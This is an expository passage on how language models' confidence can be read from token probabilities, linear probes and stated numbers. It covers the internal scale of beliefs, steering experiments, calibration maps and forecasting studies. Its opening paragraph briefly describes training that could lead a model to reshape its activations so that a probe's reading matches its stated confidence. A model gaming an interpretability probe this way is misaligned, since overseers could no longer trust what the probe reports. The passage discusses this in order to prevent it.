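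Training can also make the probe less reliable. If the probe reads the model's current activations during training, the model can earn the reward either by changing its stated confidence to match the probe's output or by changing its activations until the probe's output matches its stated confidence. Taking the probe's outputs from a frozen copy of the model removes the incentive to change the activations, although they may still shift as a side effect.

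Training stated confidence on graded answers is a better choice for anyone who wants two separate readings. The stated number and the probe would then both predict whether an answer is correct, and they would share some errors, but neither would be a copy of the other. Researchers could measure how independent they are by testing, on new questions, whether adding the stated number to the probe's output improves predictions of which answers are correct.

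## On what scale does a network hold a probability internally?

Token probabilities, linear probes and stated confidence would be easy to reconcile if a network stored each credence as a single number and each method distorted that number in its own fixed way. Log-odds are the natural candidate for its scale, and some experiments on language models support them. But in small networks for which researchers can calculate the correct beliefs, the activations often match ordinary probabilities better, and the scale can change between layers.

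### The case for log-odds

Suppose E_1 and E_2 are two pieces of evidence about a claim H, and are independent of each other both when H is true and when it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by one likelihood ratio for each piece, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

odds(H | E_1, E_2) = odds(H) × [P(E_1 | H) / P(E_1 | not H)] × [P(E_2 | H) / P(E_2 | not H)]

ln odds(H | E_1, E_2) = ln odds(H) + ln [P(E_1 | H) / P(E_1 | not H)] + ln [P(E_2 | H) / P(E_2 | not H)]

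*Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) traces this way of combining evidence to Alan Turing's codebreaking at Bletchley Park and to the statistician I. J. Good.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also add things up. Each layer adds a vector to a running total of activations called the residual stream. If the total starts at h_0 and layer l adds u_l, a linear reading after L layers is

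w·h + b = (w·h_0 + b) + w·u_1 + … + w·u_L

This has the same form as the second line of Bayes' rule. If the first term were the prior log-odds and each later term the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the reading would be the posterior log-odds. Ordinary probabilities don't add in this way.

This shows that log-odds would be convenient, but not that networks use them. Layers also contain nonlinear steps, which can convert one scale to another. Attention takes weighted averages of information from earlier tokens, and an average doesn't grow as evidence accumulates. Simple addition also fails when the fact can change over time. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) explains that the old log-odds must then be damped or shifted before the new evidence is added.

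### Adding examples and steering vectors

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether two very different influences on a model add up in log-odds. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various statements, with "Yes" or "No" as the answer. The prompt first showed up to 128 similar questions, each answered as a particular persona would answer it, such as a psychopath or a narcissist. The researchers also steered the model toward or away from the persona by adding a fixed vector at layer 12 of 32. They then measured the probability of the answer that matched the persona. Their formula for its log-odds is

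ln odds = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α)

Here m is the strength of steering and N is the number of examples. The other four numbers are fitted: b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering, a and γ set the strength of the two influences, and α reduces the effect of later examples. With made-up values of a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Examples | Steered away (m = −1) | No steering | Steered toward (m = 1) |
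|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 36 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Each column is part of an S-shaped curve. As examples are added, the persona's answer stays unlikely at first and then quickly becomes likely. Steering changes how many examples this takes. Here, the persona's answer becomes the more likely one after 16 examples without steering, about 7 with steering toward the persona, and about 28 with steering away from it.

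The researchers fitted the formula to most steering strengths and used it to predict the probabilities at the ones they had left out. Predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas. The correlation was also 0.98 for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. The formula also predicted how many examples the persona needed to take over, with a correlation of 0.97 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.91 for Qwen. It failed under strong steering, which pushed the probability back toward 0.5 whatever the prompt contained. In phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, steering had no clear effect.

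The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities is a weak test near 0 and 1, because predicting 0.99 when the actual probability is 0.9999 barely lowers the correlation. Many of the cases were near 1, since the models adopted the personas after relatively few examples.

The researchers fitted the formula to averages over 100 prompts and found that it described these better than the raw data. Averages can behave differently from individual prompts. For example, if one prompt has log-odds of −4 and another has 4, their average probability is 0.5. Adding 2 to both log-odds raises the average probability only to 0.56, a shift of 0.23 in log-odds.

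The exponent on N also means that the examples need not add up the way independent evidence would. If α is 0.5, a hundred examples have only ten times the effect of one. There is stronger evidence that steering shifts the log-odds by about the same amount however many examples the prompt contains.

Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, checked more directly whether equal pieces of evidence get equal weight. They showed seven open models a series of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. They estimated how much each position affected the difference between the two answers' final scores. When the models answered directly, the last few letters counted far more than those in the middle. When the models reasoned in writing first, the weights became nearly equal. A direct answer's log-odds may therefore be a sum of contributions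 from the evidence, but with unequal weights where the task calls for equal ones.

All of these measurements come from output tokens, whose log-odds are differences between logits. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proves that, in a simplified network, adding a steering vector shifts the logits linearly, so some of the additivity could come from the output step alone. Bigelow and colleagues steered at layer 12, many nonlinear steps before the output, so their result was not guaranteed. But it doesn't show on what scale the middle layers hold the belief.

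### Networks with known posteriors

To find the internal scale, researchers need cases where they know what the credence should be. For a trivia question, they know only whether the answer is true, so a probe trained on such questions gets its scale from the label frequencies and the fitting method. If they know that a perfect reasoner would have a credence of 0.7 after reading one text and 0.93 after another, they can check whether the activations are spaced like the probabilities or like their log-odds.

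Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) created such cases with hidden Markov models in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a symbol at each move. One of them, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. An observer who knows how the process works can use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the three states after each letter. These probabilities add up to 1, so they can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

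The researchers trained a small transformer only to predict the next letter. They then fitted a linear regression from its 64 final-layer activations to the three probabilities, and the fractal appeared. It emerged gradually during training, and it remained when they fitted the regression on 20% of the cases and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the probabilities among the sequences, the pattern collapsed to a point.

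In a second process, many different beliefs about the hidden state lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. Here the activations of all layers taken together contained the full pattern, but the final layer alone did not. Distances between the network's representations closely followed distances between the correct beliefs (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), and followed differences in next-symbol predictions much less closely (R² of 0.31). So the network carried information about the process's hidden state that it did not need to predict the next symbol.

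Since the regression was linear, these networks represented the probabilities themselves, at least approximately. The approximation could be poor near certainty, because the regression minimized squared error in probability, and mistaking 0.999 for 0.99 adds only 0.00008 to that error. A network could therefore represent extreme beliefs on a quite different scale without making the fit much worse.

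A follow-up looked at an earlier stage of the computation. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, trained one-layer transformers on Mess3 and examined the activations after attention but before the layer's last nonlinear step. They found a different fractal there, which closely matched this formula over a middle range of settings:

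belief = P(state) + Σ [P(state | token s) − P(state)]

The network added up evidence in probability instead of log-odds, with each earlier token contributing a correction calculated as if it were the only token seen. This can't be right in general, because if two independent signals would each raise a probability from 0.5 to 0.8, adding the corrections gives 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1, while Bayes' rule gives 0.94. The nonlinear step then made the pattern nearly correct. A probe would therefore find different scales before and after that step, within a single layer.

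A network that outputs log-odds may not have computed them by adding log-odds. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 transformers, with about 4,000 parameters each, on data in which one cause influences two effects. If each effect matches the cause 80% of the time, seeing one effect gives log-odds of 1.39 for the cause, and seeing two that agree gives 2.77. Attention averaged the two effects, so the direction in the activations that carried the belief had the same value after two agreeing effects as after one, and encoded which way the evidence pointed but not how much there was.

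The missing factor came mostly from the final normalization, which divides the activations by their overall size. That size was smaller after two effects, so the division enlarged the part that carried the belief. The same steering vector therefore shifted the output log-odds more after two effects than after one, whereas the shift is constant in the formula of Bigelow and colleagues. In cases left out of training, the log-odds after two agreeing effects fell short of the correct value.

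Small transformers can also output almost exactly the right probabilities. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, 2025) reports errors of 0.001 to 0.0001 bits on tasks where the correct posterior is known and a network could not have memorized it. But accurate output is compatible with any internal scale, because the network's last steps can convert from that scale to probabilities.

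### From small networks to large ones

All of these networks were trained on one narrow kind of data with a handful of hidden states. A language model learns from text with a great many overlapping hidden causes, and nobody can calculate the correct posterior for most of them. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) came closer to this setting by training a model on natural-looking text with a planted hidden variable. The model carried a linear image of the correct posterior, but it was noisier than results from the small networks suggest.

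Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six open language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, with no extra training. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. By the last quarter of a sequence, the language models' predictions had settled. Linear regressions on the activations then recovered the correct probabilities of the hidden states, with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99 depending on the model and process. When the beliefs were shuffled or random, R² was near zero.

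The researchers could also read the next letter's probabilities and log-probabilities from the same activations, about equally well. The log-probabilities are not a linear function of the beliefs, so the network must have carried them separately or in a form that allows both to be read. When the researchers steered the activations toward a different belief, the matching log-probabilities usually appeared in later layers, although not in the Gemma models. The researchers suggest that the network represents the belief first, then uses it to compute log-probabilities for its output. That would explain why Shai and colleagues found probabilities inside networks while Bigelow and colleagues found log-odds at the output.

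These results need caution because the models had up to 4,096 activations per layer, and a probe can easily read several functions of the recent letters from that many numbers. A probe fitted to one process also worked well on similar processes but poorly on dissimilar ones, so the results don't point to a general-purpose direction for probability.

A straight line may be the wrong shape when the belief is about a quantity. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B numbers drawn from a bell curve and studied how it represented their average. As the average changed, the activations followed a curved path. A probe that could tell an average of 300 from one of 350 became less accurate as the averages moved further from those it was trained on. Moving the activations in a straight line from 300 toward 700 produced an average of 500 on the way, but with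 far too wide a spread.

### Readable does not mean used

A probe can find the right probability on the right scale even if the model never uses it. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, tested whether this happens in two versions of Gemma 2 9B that recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model is given three flights, recommends one and is told which one the user wanted. An ideal assistant would use Bayes' rule to work out how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. Earlier researchers had trained one version to copy that assistant's recommendations and the other on the flights users chose.

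| Measure | Trained on the Bayesian assistant | Trained on users' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the assistant's recommendations | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Probe error for the prior (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Probe error for the posterior (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Correlation of the probe with the latest update | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy after inserting a new belief (chance is 0.5) | 0.77 | 0.52 |

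The probes worked from about layer 15 in both versions. To test whether the model used the belief they read, the researchers inserted activations typical of a different belief and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should. It often did in the first version, provided they changed many tokens and several layers at once. In the second version, the result was close to chance. Even in the first version, inserting a different belief in the upper layers had no effect, although the probes could still read the belief there.

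The researchers also calculated the best flight directly from the beliefs they had read from each version. This raised agreement with the assistant only from 0.84 to 0.86 for the first version, but from 0.69 to 0.78 for the second. The second version's activations therefore contained information about the user that its recommendations did not reflect. Someone who relied on the probe would have overestimated how well that model acts on what it has learned.

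The update probe was trained to predict the change in probability from one round to the next, which the researchers used as an approximation to the likelihood. But the same evidence changes a probability by different amounts depending on the starting probability. A probe for the strength of the evidence should instead predict the change in log-odds, or in log-probabilities when there are more than two possibilities.

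### What a probe designer can assume

A designer can reasonably expect activations to carry graded information about how likely something is, at least in tasks like these, but can't safely assume that the information is in log-odds. A logistic probe's weighted sum is in log-odds because of how researchers fit the probe, so the probe's success is little evidence of the network's own scale. Researchers have also raised and lowered the evaluation that Gemma stores just after an answer, but they haven't established its units.

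One test is to fit two linear probes to the same activations, using cases where the posterior p is known. One probe predicts p and the other predicts the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Their R² values are not directly comparable, because the difference between 0.99 and 0.9999 is large in log-odds and tiny in p. It is better to limit the first probe's outputs to values between 0 and 1, convert the second probe's outputs to probabilities, and compare the two probes' log scores on new cases.

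The test also needs extreme cases, because the two scales are nearly the same in the middle. This table shows how far a belief should lie from the 0.5 point in the activations, taking the distance for 0.8 as 1:

| Correct probability | If the network is linear in p | If it is linear in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.99 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.999 | 1.7 | 5.0 |

A designer can therefore fit a probe on posteriors between 0.2 and 0.8 and test it on more extreme ones. If the network is linear in p but the probe assumes log-odds, the probe will output about 0.91 for a belief of 0.99. If the network is linear in log-odds but the probe assumes p, it will output about 1.5, which is easy to notice because a probability can't exceed 1.

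A second test is to give the model the same evidence from different starting probabilities, such as 0.5 and 0.95. If the network uses a log-odds scale, the probe's reading should move by the same amount each time. The designer should repeat both tests at each layer of interest, since the scale can change within a layer. The designer should also steer the activations to check that the model's answers depend on what the probe reads.

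## How is a reading on one scale converted to another?

A researcher can compare channels without knowing the network's internal scale by checking each channel's readings against whether the claims are true. The researcher first collects claims with known answers and records every channel's reading for each claim. For each channel, the researcher then fits a conversion map, which turns a reading into the share of claims with that reading that were true. After testing the maps on claims that weren't used to fit them, the researcher can convert new readings and compare the results.

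The maps for all channels need to be fitted on the same claims, because a map also depends on how hard the claims were and how many were true. If the probe's map were fitted on easy claims and the map for stated confidence on hard ones, the converted readings could differ simply because one set of claims was harder.

Two converted readings of the same claim can differ even when both are calibrated. Readings from a channel that carries no information convert to the base rate for every claim, just as the forecaster always said 0.7, while a good channel's reading might convert to 0.95 for one of those claims. A calibrated reading can also be far from the model's credence, as the earlier example of a popular misconception showed.

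### Slope and offset

The simplest useful map is a straight line on the log-odds scale. If r is the reading and c is the converted probability,

ln(c/(1 − c)) = slope × ln(r/(1 − r)) + offset

In odds, this means raising the reading's odds to a power and multiplying by a constant:

c/(1 − c) = e^offset × (r/(1 − r))^slope

A slope above 1 moves readings away from 0.5, which corrects a channel whose readings are too close to 0.5. A slope between 0 and 1 moves them toward 0.5, which corrects readings that are too extreme. At a slope of 0, every reading converts to the same probability, so the readings carry no information. A negative slope means that higher readings go with fewer true claims.

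The offset adds the same amount to every log-odds value. An offset of 0.69 doubles the odds of every claim, which would suit a channel that leans toward "false". The base-rate correction for probes uses only an offset, with a slope of 1.

Made-up maps for the Danube example show how much conversion can change a comparison:

| Channel | Reading | Slope | Offset | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.875 |
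| Linear probe | 0.81 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.868 |
| Stated confidence | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.860 |

These maps convert all three readings, which implied error rates between one in fifty and one in five, to an error rate of about one in seven. Converting directly from one channel to another means finding the reading on the second channel that maps to the same probability. Here, a stated confidence of 90% corresponds to a token probability of 0.974.

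The straight-line model comes from research on how people judge probabilities. *Probabilistic Inference* uses a version by Zhang and Maloney, in which γ is a slope and p_0 is the one probability that people report without distortion:

log-odds of the report = γ × log-odds of p + (1 − γ) × log-odds of p_0

This formula gives the report for a true probability p. A conversion map reverses it, so the map's slope is 1/γ. For example, if a person or channel halves every log-odds, the conversion map has a slope of 2.

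The probabilities people report can be too moderate or too extreme. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, 22 people watched a sequence of displays and reported a relative frequency in the last one. Most overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones, so correcting their reports would take a slope above 1, but a few did the opposite. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) asked 300 novices for the probability that a white blood cell was of a type that can indicate cancer. The novices' answers were far too extreme, with an average slope of about 0.28. Ignoring a small offset, the cell was of that type only about 70% of the time when they wrote 95%.

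The same experiment included an image classifier that was right about 94% of the time but too cautious in its probabilities. Stretching its log-odds cut the reliability part of its Brier score from 0.036 to 0.005 without changing any of its classifications. One group of novices saw the classifier's original probabilities for 100 cells. In a later test without the classifier, their slope had risen from 0.29 to 0.55, though their ability to tell the cells apart had not clearly improved more than the other groups' had. A person's slope can therefore change within an hour, which makes an old conversion map wrong. Retraining a model or changing its prompt could have the same effect.

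### Ways to fit a map

**Temperature scaling** divides all the logits by a single number, the temperature T, before the softmax. T is chosen to give the best log score on graded questions. For a question with two possible answers, this is a straight-line map of the log-odds with a slope of 1/T and no offset. Fitting only one number takes relatively little data, but temperature scaling can't correct a channel that leans toward "true" or "false".

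Temperature scaling can't be applied directly to stated confidence. When a model writes "90%", the logits behind that text are for the digits. Changing the softmax temperature changes how often the model writes 90 instead of 95, but not how often it is right when it writes 90.

One can instead convert the stated number to log-odds and divide by T. For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as applying a softmax to two tokens. With more options, the two methods give different results, because the softmax also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. Suppose the leading answer has a probability of 0.5 and T is 0.5. After the softmax, its probability is 0.5 if there is one alternative, 0.67 if there are two equally likely alternatives and 0.91 if there are ten. One can't tell which case applies from a stated confidence of 50% alone.

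Stated confidences of 0% and 100% cause a further problem, because their log-odds are infinite. Researchers usually replace them with less extreme values, and the choice of values affects the whole conversion. Dai and Wang found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the questions where it wrote 100. If a researcher replaces 100% with 0.99, a map without an offset needs a slope of 0.29 to convert it to 0.79. With 0.999, the slope is 0.19, which changes the other converted readings too. For a channel that uses only a few numbers, a table of how often the answers given each number were right is often a better map.

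**Platt scaling** fits both the slope and the offset, again by minimizing the log score. Suppose a calibrated channel gives half of the claims a reading of 0.2 and half a reading of 0.8. With 100 graded claims, the 95% interval for the slope is about 0.65 to 1.35, so a reading of 0.97 could convert to anything from 0.91 to 0.99. With 1,000 claims, the interval narrows to about 0.89 to 1.11. Hegeman and colleagues also note that estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 trials or more. Platt scaling fails when the true relation isn't a straight line, and the error is hardest to notice near 0 and 1, where there are few mistakes to fit to.

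**Beta calibration** gives the two ends of the scale different slopes:

ln(c/(1 − c)) = a × ln r − b × ln(1 − r) + d

When r is close to 1, ln r is almost zero and b acts as the slope, while a acts as the slope when r is close to 0. If a and b are equal, the formula reduces to Platt scaling. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 0, a reading of 0.01 stays at 0.01, but a reading of 0.99 falls to 0.91. This would suit a model that is overconfident when it accepts claims but not when it rejects them. Fitting a third number requires more data, including enough mistakes at both ends of the scale. With too few mistakes, a or b can come out negative, which reverses the order of some readings.

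**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher reading never converts to a lower probability. It sorts the claims by reading, scores each claim 1 if true and 0 if false, and merges neighboring groups whenever the average score falls as the reading rises. For example, five claims with readings of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 might turn out false, true, false, true and true. The second and third are out of order, so they merge into a group with an average of 0.5, and the converted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

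The method can fit any rising curve, but it also easily fits chance patterns. In the example, it assigns a probability of 0 at the bottom based on one false claim and a probability of 1 at the top based on two true ones. Under the log score, a single later exception would receive an infinite penalty. The method therefore needs many more cases than Platt scaling, often a thousand or more, and some limit on how close its outputs can come to 0 and 1.

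**Rank matching** needs no outcomes at all. It takes readings of the same claims from two channels and pairs them by rank. If F_A(r) is the share of channel A's readings at or below r, the matching reading in channel B is

r_B = F_B⁻¹(F_A(r_A))

For example, if a probe output of 0.81 is higher than 90% of the probe's outputs, it converts to the stated confidence that is higher than 90% of the stated confidences. A few hundred claims are enough to convert readings in the middle of the range. The converted reading inherits any miscalibration of the channel it is converted to. Rank matching also ignores how informative each channel is. Random numbers matched to a good probe would get the probe's full range, up to 0.99 or beyond, while a map fitted to outcomes would convert them all to the base rate. Converting to a coarse scale also loses detail. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 for 42% of its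 answers in Dai and Wang's test, so 42% of another channel's readings would convert to 95.

### The same slope can help or hurt

Fitting a map takes graded cases, so a single slope that worked for every model would be convenient. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) had some success with a slope chosen in advance. It describes a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, mainly using OpenAI's o3 model. Ten agents search the news separately and each give a probability, a supervising agent tries to resolve their disagreements, and a final step stretches the result on the log-odds scale using that slope.

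The researchers added the final step because they found that models hedge toward 50%. In a test on past questions, the model had to forecast, as if it were July 2024, whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-meter freestyle world record a month later, which he did. The model put the chance of the record surviving any given week at over 99%, then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to hedge against unlikely events.

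Another of their examples is less convincing. The model gave a 60% chance that an index of US corporate bonds would rise, and it did. The index had risen in about 61% of past months, so 60% seems a reasonable forecast whatever happened afterward.

The researchers used a slope of √3, or about 1.73, which Neyman and Roughgarden had proposed in 2022, and no offset. They call this Platt scaling, although with no offset it is equivalent to temperature scaling with T = 0.58. To convert a reading, one raises its odds to the power 1.73:

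| Reading | Odds | Converted odds | Converted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.5 : 1 | 2.0 : 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 4 : 1 | 11 : 1 | 0.92 |
| 0.97 | 32 : 1 | 410 : 1 | 0.998 |

The change from 0.97 to 0.998 reduces the implied risk of error from 1 in 33 to about 1 in 400, even though it looks the smallest.

On a set of questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, the average of ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140 before correction. The researchers compared the fixed slope with maps they had fitted to data:

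| Correction | Chosen in advance | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope on the log-odds scale | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Ordinary linear regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The fixed slope did almost as well as one fitted on the benchmark. A slope fitted on another dataset gave only a little over half of the improvement, and isotonic regression fitted on that dataset gave almost none. In hindsight, the best slope for these questions was 2.27, which would have been a poor guess for many other sets.

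Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8. For an event that happens, raising a forecast from 0.995 to 0.999 improves the Brier score by only 0.000024. The result therefore supports converting 0.80 to 0.92 much more strongly than converting 0.97 to 0.998.

A year later, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied the same slope to another forecaster, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with web search. The 1,587 test questions also came from ForecastBench and were published between May and July 2026. This time the slope worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

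We would expect both results if the two forecasters had different distortions. Converting a reading of 0.80 to 0.92 lowers the expected Brier score by about 0.014 if 92% of the claims with that reading are true, but raises it by about 0.014 if 80% are true.

One likely reason for the difference is that Alur and colleagues corrected averages of ten forecasts, while Yuan and colleagues corrected single forecasts. Averages tend to be too cautious even when each forecast is calibrated. If two agents with independent evidence each move from 0.5 to 0.8, their average is 0.8, but Bayes' rule gives 0.94, which takes a slope of 2 to reach. The slope needed is smaller when the agents find much of the same news. The best slope for the median forecasts of a group of human experts was 1.72, which fits this explanation because a median also combines many opinions. But the two studies also used different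 models, prompts and questions, so averaging may not be the whole reason.

The need for correction also varies with the subject. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 16 experimental results and asked how likely a biological hypothesis was to be true, such as that a drug reduces a gene's activity in a certain kind of cell. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5.

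The models that Igoe and colleagues describe as underconfident gave probabilities that were too low across the range, rather than too close to 50%, so correcting them mainly requires a positive offset. The researchers had selected the hypotheses so that half were true. In ordinary research, most guesses about a particular drug and gene are probably wrong, so low probabilities might be reasonable there, and an offset fitted on this benchmark could make calibration worse. Telling the models to start from 0.5 improved calibration modestly but worsened their ranking of the hypotheses. Platt scaling brought calibration close to that of a model trained for the task, without changing the ranking.

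The models also changed their probabilities too much in response to new evidence. Igoe and colleagues measured each change in log-odds and compared it with the actual change in the odds that the hypothesis was true. A slope below 1 would correct these changes. A single model can therefore give probabilities that are too low and still change them too much, so neither "underconfident" nor "overconfident" describes it well.

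The direction of the distortion depends on both the model and the task, so applying a slope from another study can be worse than making no correction. A fixed slope is worth using only after testing it on graded cases from the system being studied.

### A separate offset for each source

When questions come from several sources, a single map may be wrong for all of them. Fitting a separate map for each source solves this only if every source has enough graded questions. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, uses a compromise for the nine sources in ForecastBench, with one slope and one general offset for all questions and an extra offset δ_s for each source s:

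ln(c/(1 − c)) = slope × ln(r/(1 − r)) + offset + δ_s

The fitting procedure minimizes the log score plus a penalty, λ × Σ δ_s², which keeps the extra offsets small unless the data support larger ones. With λ = 1, as Murphy used, and the log score summed over all questions, a source whose true extra offset is 1 would be given an offset of roughly 0.3 after 5 graded questions and 0.9 after 100. A source with no graded questions would get no extra offset and use the general map.

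Murphy found that the system's forecasts were overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a collection of economic and other statistics. In the main version of the system, a simple statistical method answers the DBnomics questions without a language model. The map there corrects the forecasts of the whole system, and it would need refitting if any part changed.

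Murphy measured modest gains on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and always answering 0.5 scores 50. For the open model Kimi K2.5, ordinary Platt scaling added 0.72 points when the model was given market prices and 1.48 when it was not. Including the extra offsets raised these gains to 0.98 and 1.80. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear overall gain. These figures may be slightly too favorable, because the data used to fit the map could still include forecasts for other dates on the same question.

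Separate offsets also correct only for forecasts from one source being generally too high and those from another too low. If one source's forecasts are too extreme in both directions, that source needs its own slope.

### Converting without outcomes

Researchers learn the outcomes of some claims too late or never. For these claims, they can look for distortion by checking whether the readings follow the rules of probability.

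Suppose a model has coherent credences, but a channel halves the log-odds of each one. If three candidates are equally likely to win an election and exactly one must win, the model's credence in each is 1/3, which is a log-odds of −0.69. The channel turns this into −0.35, or a reading of about 0.41. The three readings then add up to 1.24 instead of 1.

The most obvious coherence test, checking that the readings for a claim and its negation add up to 1, would not detect this distortion. If the model has a credence of 0.8 in a claim and 0.2 in its negation, the channel gives readings of 0.67 and 0.33, which still add up to 1. A claim and its negation have opposite log-odds, and multiplying both by the same number keeps them opposite. The test can detect an offset. If a channel adds 0.5 to every log-odds value and the model has a credence of 0.5 in both a claim and its negation, both readings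 are 0.62, which add up to 1.24.

A researcher can therefore combine the two tests, first using claims and their negations to find the offset, then using sets of three or more exclusive outcomes to find the slope that makes their converted readings add up to 1. In the election example, that slope is 2. Sets without a clear favorite are the most useful, because if one reading is above 0.5, a very large slope also brings the total close to 1 by moving that reading toward 1 and the others toward 0.

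Another approach is to replace the readings with the nearest coherent set, but this doesn't undo the distortion. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, measure incoherence as the smallest distance from the readings to any coherent set, and they give several ways to define distance. With the one that corresponds to the log score, the nearest set for exclusive outcomes comes from subtracting the same amount from every log-odds. That is a change of offset, while the distortion here is one of slope:

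| Outcome | Credence | Reading | Nearest coherent set | Converted with a slope of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The nearest coherent set is further from the model's credence in the first outcome than the original reading was, even though it gets a better total score than the incoherent readings whichever outcome occurs. Hess and Levine cite a theorem by Predd and colleagues that guarantees this better score.

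The weakness of the negation test also affects a well-known way of training probes without labels. Hess and Levine describe a method by Burns and colleagues that fits a probe's output q for a claim and its output q′ for the negation by minimizing

(q + q′ − 1)² + min(q, q′)²

The first term rewards outputs that add up to 1, which a probe can achieve with any slope. The second term rewards outputs near 0 and 1, so it pushes the slope upward whatever the model's credences are. Without it, a probe could get a perfect score by always outputting 0.5. Even if the method finds a direction that separates true claims from false ones, an output of 0.95 needs to be converted before it can be read as a probability.

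Finding a slope from coherence requires several assumptions:

- The model's credences are coherent to begin with.
- The channel distorts all of them by the same slope and offset, however the claims are worded.
- Exactly one of the listed outcomes must occur, and the model treats them that way.
- The researcher reads each outcome separately, since a model that sees the whole list can simply make its numbers add up to 1.

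The first assumption is the hardest to check. A model might have too high a credence in any outcome a question names, because the question draws attention to reasons for it. The readings would then add up to more than 1 even if the channel didn't distort them, and stretching them would move them away from the model's credences.

Forecasts collected by Yuan and colleagues suggest that a shared slope is often not the main problem. They generated related questions for each original one and asked about each separately. For sets of exclusive outcomes, the average squared gap between the total probability and 1 was 0.224, or a typical gap of nearly 0.5. Applying a slope of about √3 removed 5% of this error, but it should have removed most of it if the forecasts had needed that slope.

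The same slope increased the squared error for claims and their negations by 61%. If a pair of forecasts adds up to 1, it still does after stretching, but stretching magnifies any difference from 1 when the forecasts are in the middle of the range. For example, forecasts of 0.60 and 0.50 add up to 1.10, and stretching turns them into 0.67 and 0.50, which add up to 1.17. Averaging ten forecasts for each question reduced the error for negations by 76%, so most of that error was chance variation between runs. Averaging reduced the error for exclusive outcomes by only 21%.

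When readings conflict in this irregular way, coherence alone can't show which one is wrong. Yuan and colleagues describe a forecaster who gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, and the smallest change that fixes this is to make both probabilities 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve, but if they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it wrong.

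On the test questions, making the smallest changes needed for coherence improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Asking GPT-5.1 to revise its own forecasts until they were coherent made the score 4.0% worse. Training a model to revise related forecasts together after reading the reasoning behind each one improved the score by 9.3%. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%.

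## Do the three readings measure the same thing?

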